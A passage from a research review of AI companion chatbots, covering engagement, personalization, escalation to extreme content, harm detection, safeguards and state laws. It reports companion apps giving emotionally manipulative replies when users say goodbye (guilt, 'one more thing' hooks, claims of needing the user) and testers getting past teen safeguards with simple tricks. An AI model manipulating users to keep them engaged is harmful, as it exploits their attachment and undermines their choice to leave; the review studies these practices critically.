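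The closest data on sexual material that users make for themselves come from CivitAI, a site where people share image-generating models and the pictures they make with them. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) examined more than 40 million images and found that the share the site rated unsuitable for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. A change in who used the site could explain this increase, even if no one's taste escalated. Wagner and Cetinic report only the overall mix, but their dataset includes usernames and dates, so researchers could check whether individual creators' images became more explicit.

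### Recommendation systems and time spent

Personalized feeds keep people watching longer. The strongest evidence comes from *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025), an experiment run with an Indian platform similar to TikTok. About 2 million randomly chosen users saw randomly picked posts for a month, while 6 million others kept their personalized feeds. Users who saw random posts spent 35% less time on the platform, and those whose feeds had changed most spent more time on other apps.

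Random posts are a crude alternative to personalized recommendations, but improvements to an already good system also increase use. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) studied 8.6 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days. Subscribers who received every improvement to the recommendation system watched more than those who kept a frozen version. All of the researchers worked at Netflix during the project. On a smaller scale, *WatchLens* (2026) reports that people's sessions grew longer when the page around each short video suggested similar ones.

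Companions adapt to the user at least as closely as a feed does, so they will probably hold people's attention better than chatbots that don't adapt. But personalization could raise use once without making it keep rising, and none of these experiments shows that the gap between people with and without personalization would widen year after year.

### Recommendation systems and extreme content

Researchers disagree more about content, partly because they use different methods. In an audit, researchers create accounts, have software act as the user and record what the system recommends. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) notes that early audits found YouTube's recommendations led towards extreme videos, while more recent studies found they led towards popular, moderate ones. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms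 at Scale* (2026), an audit of X, found that the algorithmic feed amplified toxic and polarizing posts. For left-leaning accounts, it amplified polarizing posts by 37%. The feed also amplified right-leaning posts for those accounts, so it was not simply matching their tastes.

Audits measure what people could see, but users don't click on everything a system suggests. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) uses a simulation to explain how an algorithm can favor extreme content without increasing how much of it people watch. Blindly following the recommendations would lead to niche material, but most simulated users skipped it because it had little value to them, and the system could then learn to recommend it less.

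Kalra's experiment, which measured real behavior, supports this account. Users with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts, which in this study mostly meant abuse aimed at India's Muslim minority, but they were 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. With random feeds, users who had previously seen very little of this material saw 13 toxic posts in the month instead of 10, but did not share more of them. Kalra estimates that cutting a person's exposure by 1% reduces their toxic sharing by only 0.16%. Users' existing tastes seem to have mattered much more than what the algorithm showed them, at least over a month.

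The Netflix results are similar. Better recommendations moved viewing from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles and had minimal effect on the most obscure ones. Aridor and colleagues think this is because the system has too little data on obscure titles, and few subscribers would like them best. But obscure titles aren't necessarily extreme, and a companion can write an unusual scene without data from other users.

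*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that imitated YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect on participants' attitudes. Participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so slower effects remain possible.

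Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, covered a longer period. They surveyed 1,100 American adults twice, a year apart, about their support for illegal or violent action on issues such as abortion and immigration, and obtained their YouTube histories for the time between. Of those whose support had risen most, 52 had enough viewing history to analyze. Their videos contained 13% more language of grievance and 7% more angry language than those watched by people whose views were stable. Over the year, their exposure to angry language fell by 31% and to grievance by 20%. If increasingly angry videos had driven the change, exposure should have risen. The videos these people watched seem to have been different from the start.

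The main evidence on the other side is *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), in which people chose news items from ranked lists. Rewarding active engagement in the ranking raised clicks on extreme items by about 20%. People with more extreme views engaged more actively, which pushed the items they liked up the list for everyone. A private conversation has no such list, but companion apps display popular characters. If heavy users with harsh tastes send most of the messages, they could influence which characters newcomers see first.

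This research covers only politics, hate and general entertainment, and a taste for violent sex may not change the way a political opinion does. The research suggests that, for typical users, matching content closely to their preferences increases the time they spend more reliably than it changes their tastes. It provides little evidence about a small group whose tastes might change a great deal.

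### What the provider adds

Developers shape companions too. They commonly train chatbots by showing people alternative replies and adjusting the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. Kirk and colleagues note that these ratings usually come from single interactions, when warmth is most appealing. That appeal faded during their trial, so first impressions overstated how much people would like warmth later. Across 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, relationship-seeking behavior rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. Training on quick ratings may explain the trend, although the researchers didn't test this. Ratings from the twentieth session would also have favored the warm chatbots, but by a smaller margin.

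Some companions also make it harder to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user on six apps, say goodbye after four exchanges, and record the reply, collecting 200 replies from each app. On the five commercial apps, 37.4% of replies were emotionally manipulative, with rates of 13.5% on Chai, 31% on Replika and 59% on PolyBuzz. Common tactics included complaining that the user was leaving too soon and implying that the bot would suffer. None of the replies from the sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, was manipulative. Users write the characters on several apps, so the audit can't show how many of the manipulative replies reflect a deliberate company policy.

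The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults who had chatted with a bot for 15 minutes. After an ordinary goodbye, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When the bot replied that it wanted to say "one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. When it said that it existed only for them and needed them, they stayed for 42 seconds. Curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement, not enjoyment. Of 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative goodbye, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

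Manipulative replies to goodbyes probably have a small effect on total use. In three sets of chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23% included a goodbye. If 23% do, 37.4% of the replies to those goodbyes are manipulative, and each manipulative reply adds 82 seconds, as with the strongest tactic, the average conversation would grow by about seven seconds (0.23 × 0.374 × 82). The extra time would fall mostly on heavy users, because more than half of the longest conversations included a goodbye.

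Some of these tactics could also drive people away. In a separate experiment, people who read a reply in which the bot grabbed the user's arm rated their intention to quit the app at 74 out of 100, compared with 46 after a neutral goodbye. The curiosity hook did not raise the rating, which was 43. A company that tests goodbyes for their effect on session length and complaints would therefore tend to choose the hook. No one has followed users for months to see whether the hook brings them back more or less often.

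Companies can also appeal to a user's attachment when the user tries to close an account. Neuroscience News' *The Rise of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) reports that Character.AI warned users who were leaving that they would lose "the love we shared" and their memories.

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform's sleep reminder campaign, which was meant to reduce late-night use. Late-night use instead rose by 14.75%, and total use by 2.18%. They explain that the campaign revealed unexpected demand for the content it promoted, and the recommendation system changed what it showed people in response. The effects lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. An AI companion that adapts to each user's replies could learn from responses to a well-meant message in a similar way.

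### Does early use set the path?

Even if people don't spend more time with a companion, using one might change whom they turn to next. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that this process is path-dependent, meaning that early choices make some later ones more likely. In their account, people ask a general assistant for help with an email, mention that they are upset and get a kind reply. They then think better of AI as a source of comfort and go back to it with the next problem. Friends are sometimes busy or asleep, so going back to them seems harder.

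In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants said at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a person or an AI. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could talk about anything, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences barely changed among those assigned impersonal topics. Because the researchers assigned topics at random, the trial is good evidence that personal conversations with an AI change what people say they prefer.

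Path dependence also requires that the new preference leads people to confide in friends less, and that this strengthens the preference further. The trial didn't test either step. Daily use stayed flat, which doesn't suggest such a cycle, and neither do the results on emotional dependence.

Social media provides better evidence that early exposure can have lasting effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved 0.12 standard deviations towards more conservative positions on current issues. People who switched to the chronological feed showed no comparable change. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after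 it was turned off. The feed did not significantly affect hostility between the parties. A companion's saved memories and characters might persist in the same way, so removing a feature later may not undo its effects.

### One case in 11, for a million users

Kirk and colleagues' result was one extra case for every 11 people who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot instead of debating politics with a cold one. At that rate, there would be about 91,000 extra cases per million people (1,000,000 ÷ 11). With the rough range of 7 to 34 calculated earlier, the total could be 29,000 to 143,000.

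A case here means only that sadness rose and liking fell, not that someone received a diagnosis, lost a job or self-harmed. About 180,000 of the million would show the same pattern after political debates with a cold chatbot. The contrast is also larger than in most real choices, because the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly warm.

Estimating injuries from cases requires knowing the share of cases that lead to harm, which no one has measured. If it were 1 in 100, there would be about 910 extra injuries per million people, and if it were 1 in 1,000, about 91. It could also be zero. The pattern may also miss some of the people most at risk. Someone who gave up sleep for a companion would not count as a case if they liked it more each week.

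### Grading the predictions

In the table, well-supported predictions are based on large randomized experiments or on records that follow the same people over time. Weakly supported predictions are based on short trials, self-reports or evidence from a different product. Untested predictions have no direct evidence for or against them.

Even the well-supported predictions may not last, because companies keep changing their products. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits and got different results on questions as basic as how watch time affects later recommendations.

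| Prediction | Grade | Main reason | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most users' time with a companion will level off or fall | Well supported | Gambling accounts, companion trials and a year of Character.AI surveys | Records from the first day, including people who quit, in which the typical user's time still rises after six months |
| Warm companions cause more attachment than cold ones in the first month | Well supported | A large randomized trial | A repeat with current models that finds no difference |
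| Emotional goodbyes lengthen the session in which they occur | Well supported | Two randomized experiments | A test on a real service in which users leave just as quickly |
| Closer fit will make people use companions more | Weakly supported | Strong results for feeds, but not for companions | A trial with unlimited use in which memory and custom characters add no time |
| Attachment will keep growing for months | Weakly supported | Four weeks of answers, with most of the rise in the last | Monthly measurements that level off while people still have access |
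| Companions will lead people to confide in friends less | Weakly supported | Stated preferences after 28 days | Diaries showing that people given personal conversations contact friends as often as others |
| Most users will not move to more extreme sexual content | Weakly supported | The Zagreb survey and experiments on feeds | First-day chat logs in which most users' own requests grow more extreme |
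| Exact fit will reduce the drift to extreme material | Untested | Only the argument that it ends the search | A trial in which users with custom characters ask for stronger scenes than users with fixed ones |
| Companions will cause a minority to escalate in content | Untested | Individual accounts that can't separate cause from prior taste | A large trial in which just as many users escalate when the bot never goes further than they do |

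## Do limits, warnings and monitoring reduce harm?

Some of these measures reduce gambling, but few researchers have tested them on people who use AI companions. In trials with gamblers, results ranged from no effect to a drop of more than a quarter in the heaviest customers' losses. The main measure that researchers have tested on companion users is making the chatbot less relationship-seeking. Companies mostly test the other measures by grading what the chatbot writes.

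### Limits and messages for gamblers

A deposit limit caps the amount a customer can pay into an account in a day, week or month. In *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) randomly assigned 4,328 Finnish customers of an online operator to see either a prompt to set a limit or no prompt. The prompt led many more people to set a limit, but over the next 90 days the prompted customers lost about as much money as the others. Customers could choose any amount, and some probably set limits higher than what they would have spent anyway.

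Compulsory limits are harder to evaluate because operators and governments usually impose them on everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group. Norway's state-owned operator, Norsk Tipping, makes every customer set a loss limit. *The Effect of Loss-Limit Reminders on Gambling Behavior* (Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths, 2018) found that players who got a message on reaching 80% of their limit gambled less afterwards than similar players who got none. But the operator didn't choose the recipients at random, and people who have just lost most of a month's limit are often gambling more than usual, so they might have cut back without the message.

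Pop-up messages have small effects. In *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up*, Auer and Griffiths (2015) studied a message that appeared after 1,000 spins in a row. A plain version led 0.67% of the players who saw it to stop. A fuller version, which told players how few people gamble for that long and corrected common mistaken beliefs, led 1.39% to stop, or about one extra player for every 140 messages. Pop-ups cost almost nothing, so even this small effect may be worth having.

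Personal contact had the largest effect. Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Out to Big Losers*, divided customers from the 0.5% who lost the most at Norsk Tipping into three matched groups of 1,003. One group got a phone call about their losses, one got a letter, and one was not contacted. They measured expected losses (the amount staked multiplied by the game's built-in margin) to remove the effect of luck. Over 12 weeks, expected losses fell by 29% in the phone group, 15% in the letter group and 3% in the group that was not contacted.

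The trial measured gambling with only one operator, so it would have missed any money that customers may have moved to foreign sites. It also measured spending, not debt or distress. Still, the callers had the advantage of knowing exactly how much each customer had lost, whereas a companion company that phoned its heaviest chatbot users would not know whether their use had done any harm.

### China's limits on children's gaming

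From late 2019, China limited people under 18 to 90 minutes of online games on most days and three hours on public holidays. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 7 billion hours of play from over two billion accounts in China. It classed play as heavy if an account was active for more than four hours a day, six days a week, and found no evidence that heavy play fell among these accounts after the limits began.

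The researchers found no credible fall in heavy play after the rules took effect. An account was 1.14 times as likely to play heavily in any given week as before, but they had decided in advance that only a doubling or halving would matter in practice, so they did not treat this as a real increase. Results were similar for the stricter 2021 rules, which cut play to three hours a week.

The records didn't include players' ages. Most of the accounts may have belonged to adults, whom the rules didn't cover, so the total could have hidden a drop in children's play. Children could also have played on a parent's account, in which case the rule failed but the data would look the same. The study is good evidence that the limits did not reduce heavy play overall, and weaker evidence about what happened to the children who obeyed them. A daily cap on minors' use of a companion app would face a similar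 difficulty, since it works only if the company knows who is a minor and the child has no other chatbot to turn to.

### Markers of harm in gambling accounts

Gambling operators also try to identify customers who need help. In *Applying the DSM-5 Criteria for Gambling Disorder to Online Gambling*, Catania and Griffiths (2021) described how each of the nine diagnostic criteria might show up in a customer's account. Preoccupation might appear as many hours online, many active days and large daily deposits. Loss of control might appear when a customer cancels a withdrawal to keep playing, or removes a limit they had set. Someone who registers several credit cards or keeps asking customer service for free bonuses may be running out of money.

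Other criteria are hard for an operator to observe. It can't tell that a customer gambles to escape a low mood or has put a marriage at risk unless the customer mentions it or a relative gets in touch. It sees that a customer gets irritable when trying to stop only if the customer is abusive to staff.

Catania, who worked for the company that owned the betting site Unibet, and Griffiths applied these markers to 982 of the site's British customers during their first three months. The marker for tolerance worked badly because more than four-fifths of them had gone from one active day in their first week to six in their last, so a warning for rising use would have flagged most customers. The study included only people who had gambled on at least 21 days, which left out those who tried the site and soon stopped. Among all new players on the French lottery site, only about a tenth gambled on more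 days over time. How common a marker appears therefore depends on which customers a study includes.

Catania and Griffiths sorted the 982 customers by their markers into four groups, which they labeled non-problem, at-risk, financially vulnerable and emotionally vulnerable. They didn't give the customers a questionnaire, so nobody knows how many people in the "at-risk" group had a gambling problem.

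Auer, Ricijas and colleagues (2023), in *Development of the Online Problem Gambling Behavior Index*, asked 10,000 players on the Croatian lottery's website about 12 behaviors that an operator could in principle see, such as gambling for more than four hours a day, topping up during a session, immediately betting winnings again and hitting a self-imposed limit. The players also completed the Problem Gambling Severity Index questionnaire. Scores on the two measures correlated at 0.68, and the behaviors accounted for about half of the variation in Problem Gambling Severity Index scores.

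That is a fairly strong link, but it probably overstates what an operator could learn from account data. Players reported their behavior and their problems in the same sitting, so someone inclined to admit to one would probably admit to the other. Chasing losses also appears in both questionnaires. Some of the clearest markers were rare, with only 40 players in 10,000 saying they almost always complained to customer service about losses.

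Accuracy figures for such markers are also easy to misread. In the Croatian sample, 7.1% of players were problem gamblers, so a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 93% of the time. The measures that matter are sensitivity (the share of problem gamblers the program finds) and specificity (the share of other people it correctly leaves unflagged). Auer and colleagues describe an earlier three-question screen, based on how often and how long people gambled, that picked out all 14 problem gamblers among 1,398 people. Perfect sensitivity on 14 cases is encouraging, but it has to be judged alongside specificity, because flagging all 1,398 people would also have found all 14.

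Many earlier studies tested markers of harm by whether they predicted self-exclusion, in which users ask a company to block them. Self-exclusion is an imperfect sign of harm because some users may do it out of annoyance with the company, so the studies' programs may partly have learned to predict annoyance.

### A detector for a companion app

Suppose a companion app has a million users, of whom 2%, or 20,000, are in trouble. Its detector has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It correctly flags 16,000 of the 20,000 and misses 4,000. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980,000 users, or 49,000 people. Of the 65,000 users flagged, about one in four is in trouble (16,000 ÷ 65,000).

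No company has published figures this good for a companion detector. The result also depends heavily on how common the problem is and on the detector's specificity, as the table shows with sensitivity held at 80%.

| Users in trouble | Specificity | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 16,000 | 49,000 | 25% |
| 2% | 99% | 16,000 | 9,800 | 62% |
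| 0.5% | 95% | 4,000 | 49,750 | 7% |
| 0.5% | 99% | 4,000 | 9,950 | 29% |

Raising specificity from 95% to 99% greatly reduces false alarms, but a company usually does this by requiring stronger evidence before it flags anyone, so it misses more people in trouble.

Some users would also be wrongly flagged more often than others. Every week, any marker based on late hours would flag Marta, the nurse who talks to her companion through her night shifts.

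### Detecting overreliance in conversations

Companion companies have records of what users tell the chatbot, which gambling operators mostly lack. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could find signs of emotional overreliance in such records. They defined overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy, and listed 14 behaviors that might show it. Human coders marked these behaviors in 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. The coders separately marked signs of harm from the relationship with the AI, such as distress or lost confidence in one's own judgment.

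At least one of the 14 behaviors appeared in 72 conversations (63%), but harm appeared in only 12 (10.5%). So at most one in six conversations with a sign of overreliance also showed harm. The list of behaviors is broad. The most frequent, with more than a third of all instances, was sharing details of one's private life, which is what many people use a companion for. Another was treating the AI as a genuine companion, and one example was a user who asked a character about its life as a spy.

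Nguyen and colleagues report that language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviors satisfactorily. The models entirely missed the two closest to problematic use, which were compulsive return to the chatbot and saying that one no longer needed to talk to other people. But these behaviors appeared only once and five times, respectively, so the models had few chances to detect them. For each behavior, the researchers reported the best of up to 24 combinations of model and method, and they chose and scored it on the same conversations. The scores would probably be lower on new conversations.

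The behaviors were also much more common in the test than in real chats, with one test message in five containing the behavior being detected. For example, users deferred to the AI on emotional judgments in only about 0.7% of their messages in the real conversations (87 of 12,726). The best detector for this behavior scored 0.93 on a measure that combines the share of cases it found and the share of its flags that were right. If both shares were 93%, and it wrongly flagged ordinary messages as often as test messages without the behavior, only about 27% of its flags would be right in real use. That estimate is probably too low, because half of the test messages without this behavior contained one of the other 13, which made them harder to tell apart than ordinary chat. If all of its false flags came from those harder messages, about 67% of its flags would be right.

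These figures are for single messages, and Nguyen and colleagues argue that companies should respond to patterns that recur and build up. That should reduce false alarms, although they haven't tested this. Five conversations contained about 61% of all the messages with signs of overreliance, so a rule based on repetition would at least apply mostly to a few people.

Sexual and romantic role-play would be particularly hard to monitor because a character's despair or devotion may not reflect the user's own feelings. Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 of 155 transcripts by hand because they consisted only of storytelling. A detector on Character.AI would have to separate storytelling from users' own feelings automatically, millions of times a day.

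Questionnaires may not reliably identify who is in trouble. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who agreed that they were dependent on AI did not, as a group, score as dependent on existing scales. They mostly described handing over tasks and losing skills, whereas several scales measure signs of addiction or emotional attachment. A detector that flagged these people would match their own account but contradict the scales, so companies would first have to decide which problem they want to detect.

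### What a flag can justify

When three flags in four are wrong, the response should be easy for a person who is fine to ignore. In the million-user example, the detector flags 49,000 people wrongly and 16,000 correctly. Acting on the flags does more good than harm only if it helps each person in trouble more than about three times as much as it harms each person who isn't. A private message that shows users how their hours have changed and offers them a limit easily meets that condition. Suspending the account probably doesn't, since it could cut 49,000 people off from something they value, and some of them would grieve for it.

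Stronger action needs a second check. If a second test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would keep 12,800 of the 16,000 correct flags and only 2,450 of the 49,000 wrong ones, so 84% of the remaining flags would be right. It would also raise the number of people missed from 4,000 to 7,200. Real tests are unlikely to be independent. For example, a second test that also used hours would flag Marta again. Asking her might work better, because a short questionnaire that she can decline would show whether she has tried to stop, which the logs can't.

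Uncertainty about which flagged users are in trouble also makes responses harder to evaluate. If a message solves the problem for 20% of people in trouble, but only a quarter of recipients are in trouble, it helps 5% of the whole group. Detecting that effect takes roughly 16 times as many people as it would if every recipient were in trouble. A company with 65,000 flags could still run that trial easily by sending the message to a random half.

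Monitoring has drawbacks even if no one acts on it. To find 20,000 people in trouble, the company must scan the conversations of a million, including their sexual fantasies, complaints about their partners and accounts of abuse. If employees check each flag by reading the chat, they will read the private conversations of 49,000 people who are not in trouble. A list of users classed as emotionally dependent would also be useful to advertisers, blackmailers and a spouse's divorce lawyer. Users who know that someone may read their chats may stop confiding or move to a service with no safeguards, as some have done to get around sexual filters.

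Companies can reduce the loss of privacy from monitoring. Nguyen and colleagues ran their models on their own computers because the chats were too sensitive to send to outside providers, and a company could do the same or run a small model on the user's phone. It could also start with usage data, which reveals less than the conversations do. In Milton and colleagues' survey, how often people used chatbots correlated at 0.53 with feeling dependent, while using them to manage feelings correlated at only 0.35. The survey relied on young people's reports of their own use of general assistants, so the comparison may not hold for companions. Still, it suggests that companies should find out how much more they would learn from reading chats before they start.

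### Warnings to people who look for illegal material

The case for scanning is stronger for finding child sexual abuse material, because the harm falls on someone else and the material is illegal whether or not its user is in trouble. Warnings seem to deter some people. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access "Barely Legal" Pornography*, set up a fake website that advertised pornography with young-looking adults. When young men clicked on the advertisement, the researchers randomly assigned them either to see a warning or to go straight to the site's entry page. Men who saw a warning were less likely to try to enter. The advertised material was legal, so these men may have been easier or harder to deter than people who search for abuse images.

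A larger test began on Pornhub's British site in March 2022. People who searched for terms linked to child abuse saw a warning and a chatbot that offered help from Stop It Now, a service run by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation. In *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (2024), Joel Scanlan and colleagues at the University of Tasmania found that such searches fell during the trial. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 490 clicks to the service's website, or one for every 5,700 appearances, so the warning and chatbot seem to have worked mainly by discouraging people from searching. But the trial had no control group, and some people may have searched elsewhere.

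OpenAI adopted a similar approach in November 2026. Its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced interventions that interrupt harmful behavior and direct people to help. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), a user who tries to find abuse material in ChatGPT sees a warning that explains the consequences. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, while specialist support stays available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. Scanlan and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation advised the company.

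OpenAI hasn't yet published results for these warnings. Starting with a short pause is sensible because some flags will be wrong, but the pause goes further than the British trial did, so its effects could differ. Some people may use a day without access to seek help, and others may switch to an image generator that doesn't check.

OpenAI released a new image classifier at the same time, and its partners have reported their first figures. On the image platform fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, a video company, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures aren't directly comparable, since a company may not ban every user whose flag was correct, but they show why a person needs to review a flag before a company closes an account or calls the police.

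### What AI companies have tried

Companies have added several safeguards to chatbots, and the law now requires some of them in certain places. The table lists what is known about each.

| Measure | Evidence so far | Tested on users' outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Less relationship-seeking behavior | Four-week randomized trial by Kirk and colleagues | Yes: less attachment, no change in average mental health |
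| Break reminders | No published trial in companions | No |
| Training against emotional reliance | Grades for the model's replies | No |
| Alerts to parents | Testers posing as children | No |
| Classifiers for overreliance | Agreement with human coders | No |

Break reminders are the simplest of these measures. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety document that accompanies the model, describes prompts that encourage teenagers to take a break after using ChatGPT for a long time. Judging by the gambling pop-ups, perhaps one person in 100 would stop on seeing a reminder. Reminders can also backfire, as the sleep campaign on a short-video platform did by increasing late-night use. Any company that shows reminders could test them cheaply by withholding them from a random group of adults and comparing the two groups' weekly hours, sleep and mood.

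Laboratories put more effort into testing their models' replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. OpenAI also introduced a test for emotional reliance, in which a language model checks whether replies break the company's rules against encouraging unhealthy dependence or attachment. A score of 1 means that no replies broke the rules.

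The scores are now high. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.92 on difficult examples with teenage users, about the same as earlier models. OpenAI also tests models in long conversations with simulated users who try to draw out bad replies, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.96 and the previous default model scored 0.99. That is about four bad replies in every 100 instead of one, although OpenAI considered the two models broadly comparable and saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new model with real users. The company's voice models, which sound more like a person, started much lower. On written scenarios designed to be difficult, OpenAI reports 0.72 for its old voice model and 0.91 for the replacement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card from October, also includes simulated mental health conversations.

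OpenAI warns that these scores don't measure how often bad replies occur in ordinary use, because the tests concentrate on hard cases. The scores also don't measure whether users become less dependent. A model that never tells a user it needs them might score 1 while the user still gives up sleep to talk to it. Researchers could test for this by comparing users' attachment before and after an update that raised the score, or better, by randomly assigning users to the old or new version.

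Outside testers have found that some safeguards don't work as companies describe them. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, but when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, the parent received no alert. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) says the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group whose research supports a lawsuit against OpenAI, reported similar failures in November. The group judged 41% of replies to simulated children harmful, and 82% when testers used simple tricks to get around the safeguards.

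Both groups chose prompts likely to expose failures, so their percentages don't describe an average teenager's chats. The missing alerts are stronger evidence, because the testers had stated the danger outright. OpenAI may have set a high threshold to spare families false alarms, trading sensitivity for specificity. But a missed case of suicidal thoughts can end in death, while a false alarm usually leads to an awkward conversation, so a company can justify accepting far more false alarms for suicidal thoughts than for long hours of chatting.

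## Which legal duties on companion providers does the evidence support?

The best-supported duties would make sense even if nobody's use escalated. They include helping users in crisis, telling people they are talking to a machine, keeping sexual content away from children and letting outsiders check what companies do. Lawmakers have also passed rules aimed at dependence, such as break reminders, time limits and restrictions on memory. Less evidence supports these rules, and some evidence counts against them. Most of the strictest new rules protect minors, but the companion trials recruited adults.

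### Twelve American states

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, compared the laws twelve states had passed by September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Ten also impose duties towards minors, usually to take "reasonable measures" to block sexually explicit content and emotional manipulation.

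The laws differ most in how much a provider must find out. Most of the duties towards minors apply only when a provider knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18, but Colorado and Georgia require providers to estimate ages. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has referred them to a crisis service, Oregon requires the provider to intervene further, based on clinical best practice. Connecticut forbids companies to offer minors a companion that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a similar bill in 2025 (California Legislature, *AB 1064*, 2025).

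Newsom instead signed SB 243 in October 2025. The law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). General assistants such as ChatGPT probably qualify, because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not why it was built. Customer service bots, simple voice assistants and narrow video game characters are exempt.

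SB 243 requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and to publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027 they must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

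The law has two gaps that matter for escalation. Its rule on sexual content for minors covers explicit images and direct statements that the minor should have sex, but it doesn't clearly cover written role-play, a common form of sexual use. The annual reports won't cover hours, spending or attachment, so they can't show whether anyone's use is growing.

### California's audits and defaults

In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The law requires operators to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion, and to reduce the risks they find (full text in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

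Operators that admit children must limit them to one hour per session and two hours a day, and switch off push notifications and memory of past conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging breaks.

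The law also affects some adults. An operator must either determine each user's age, mainly from a signal that the phone's operating system or app store sends, or give everyone the children's protections. On a service that chose not to check ages, Marta would reach the daily limit during her two-hour night-shift chats unless the company knew she was an adult.

Large operators must have an independent audit by January 2029 and every two years after that. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and describes any tests of whether its safeguards work. The attorney general gets a summary and can ask for the full report, but the public sees only a high-level summary. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, probably including most firms that make dedicated companions, are exempt until 2032.

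Under the California law, when a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, an operator can either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, overstates this duty by reporting that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

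The law also seems to leave a six-month gap. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors without setting a date for the deletion, and California laws normally take effect in the January after they are signed. The new law's duties towards children start on 1 July 2027. For the first half of 2027, the state may therefore require neither the old break reminders for minors nor the new time limits, although companies can keep the reminders voluntarily.

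### New York's twelve banned features

New York went further on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B. From 1 January 2027, the law bans twelve "unsafe" features for users under 18. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) sets out all twelve.

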